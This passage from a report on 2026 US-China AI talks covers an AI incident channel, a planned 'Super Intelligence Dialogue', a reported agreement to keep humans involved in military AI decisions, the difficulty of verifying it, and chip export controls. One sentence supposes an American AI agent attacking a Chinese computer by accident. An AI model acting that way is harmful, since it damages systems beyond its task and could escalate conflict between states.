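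CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments then announced a channel for handling AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications. The White House also promised that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's account was more general, citing Xi's view that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse, according to Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026).

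The incident channel is modest but useful. If an American AI agent attacked a Chinese computer by accident, Washington could use the channel to explain quickly what had happened. Neither side would have to reveal how many chips it had or agree to develop AI more slowly.

#### What the two sides said after Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced its new limits on rented chips. In a television interview the next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The second promise is narrower, because many military decisions are not major actions.

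According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the version from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which Xi said the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account also mentioned no specific limits on military systems. The Chinese and American accounts are compatible, but only the American one describes a military commitment.

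Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version of the idea covers more operations, but Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither government has explained how it would monitor the other, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Counting chips would not help, since the same chip can run software that recommends targets to an officer or software that selects them without human approval.

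Trump rejected global AI regulation when he spoke in Shenzhen, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on security risks. The Chinese Foreign Ministry wrote that Trump had also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but it described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He gave no details or timetable. The announcement does not strictly contradict his speech in Shenzhen, because he could reject global rules and still accept a bilateral agreement. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* relays the Chinese account, which promised greater cooperation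 on AI.

American officials did not offer to relax the chip controls in return. Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none, though he warned that China would then make its own. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models, but he also estimated that China was probably "many years behind" in chips. If he is right about the chips, the United States has more room for caution than he implied when he argued for keeping the lead.

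As of early December, neither government appears to have published terms for the guardrails or a text of the military agreement. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, when they will also have to deal with the expiring tariff truce.
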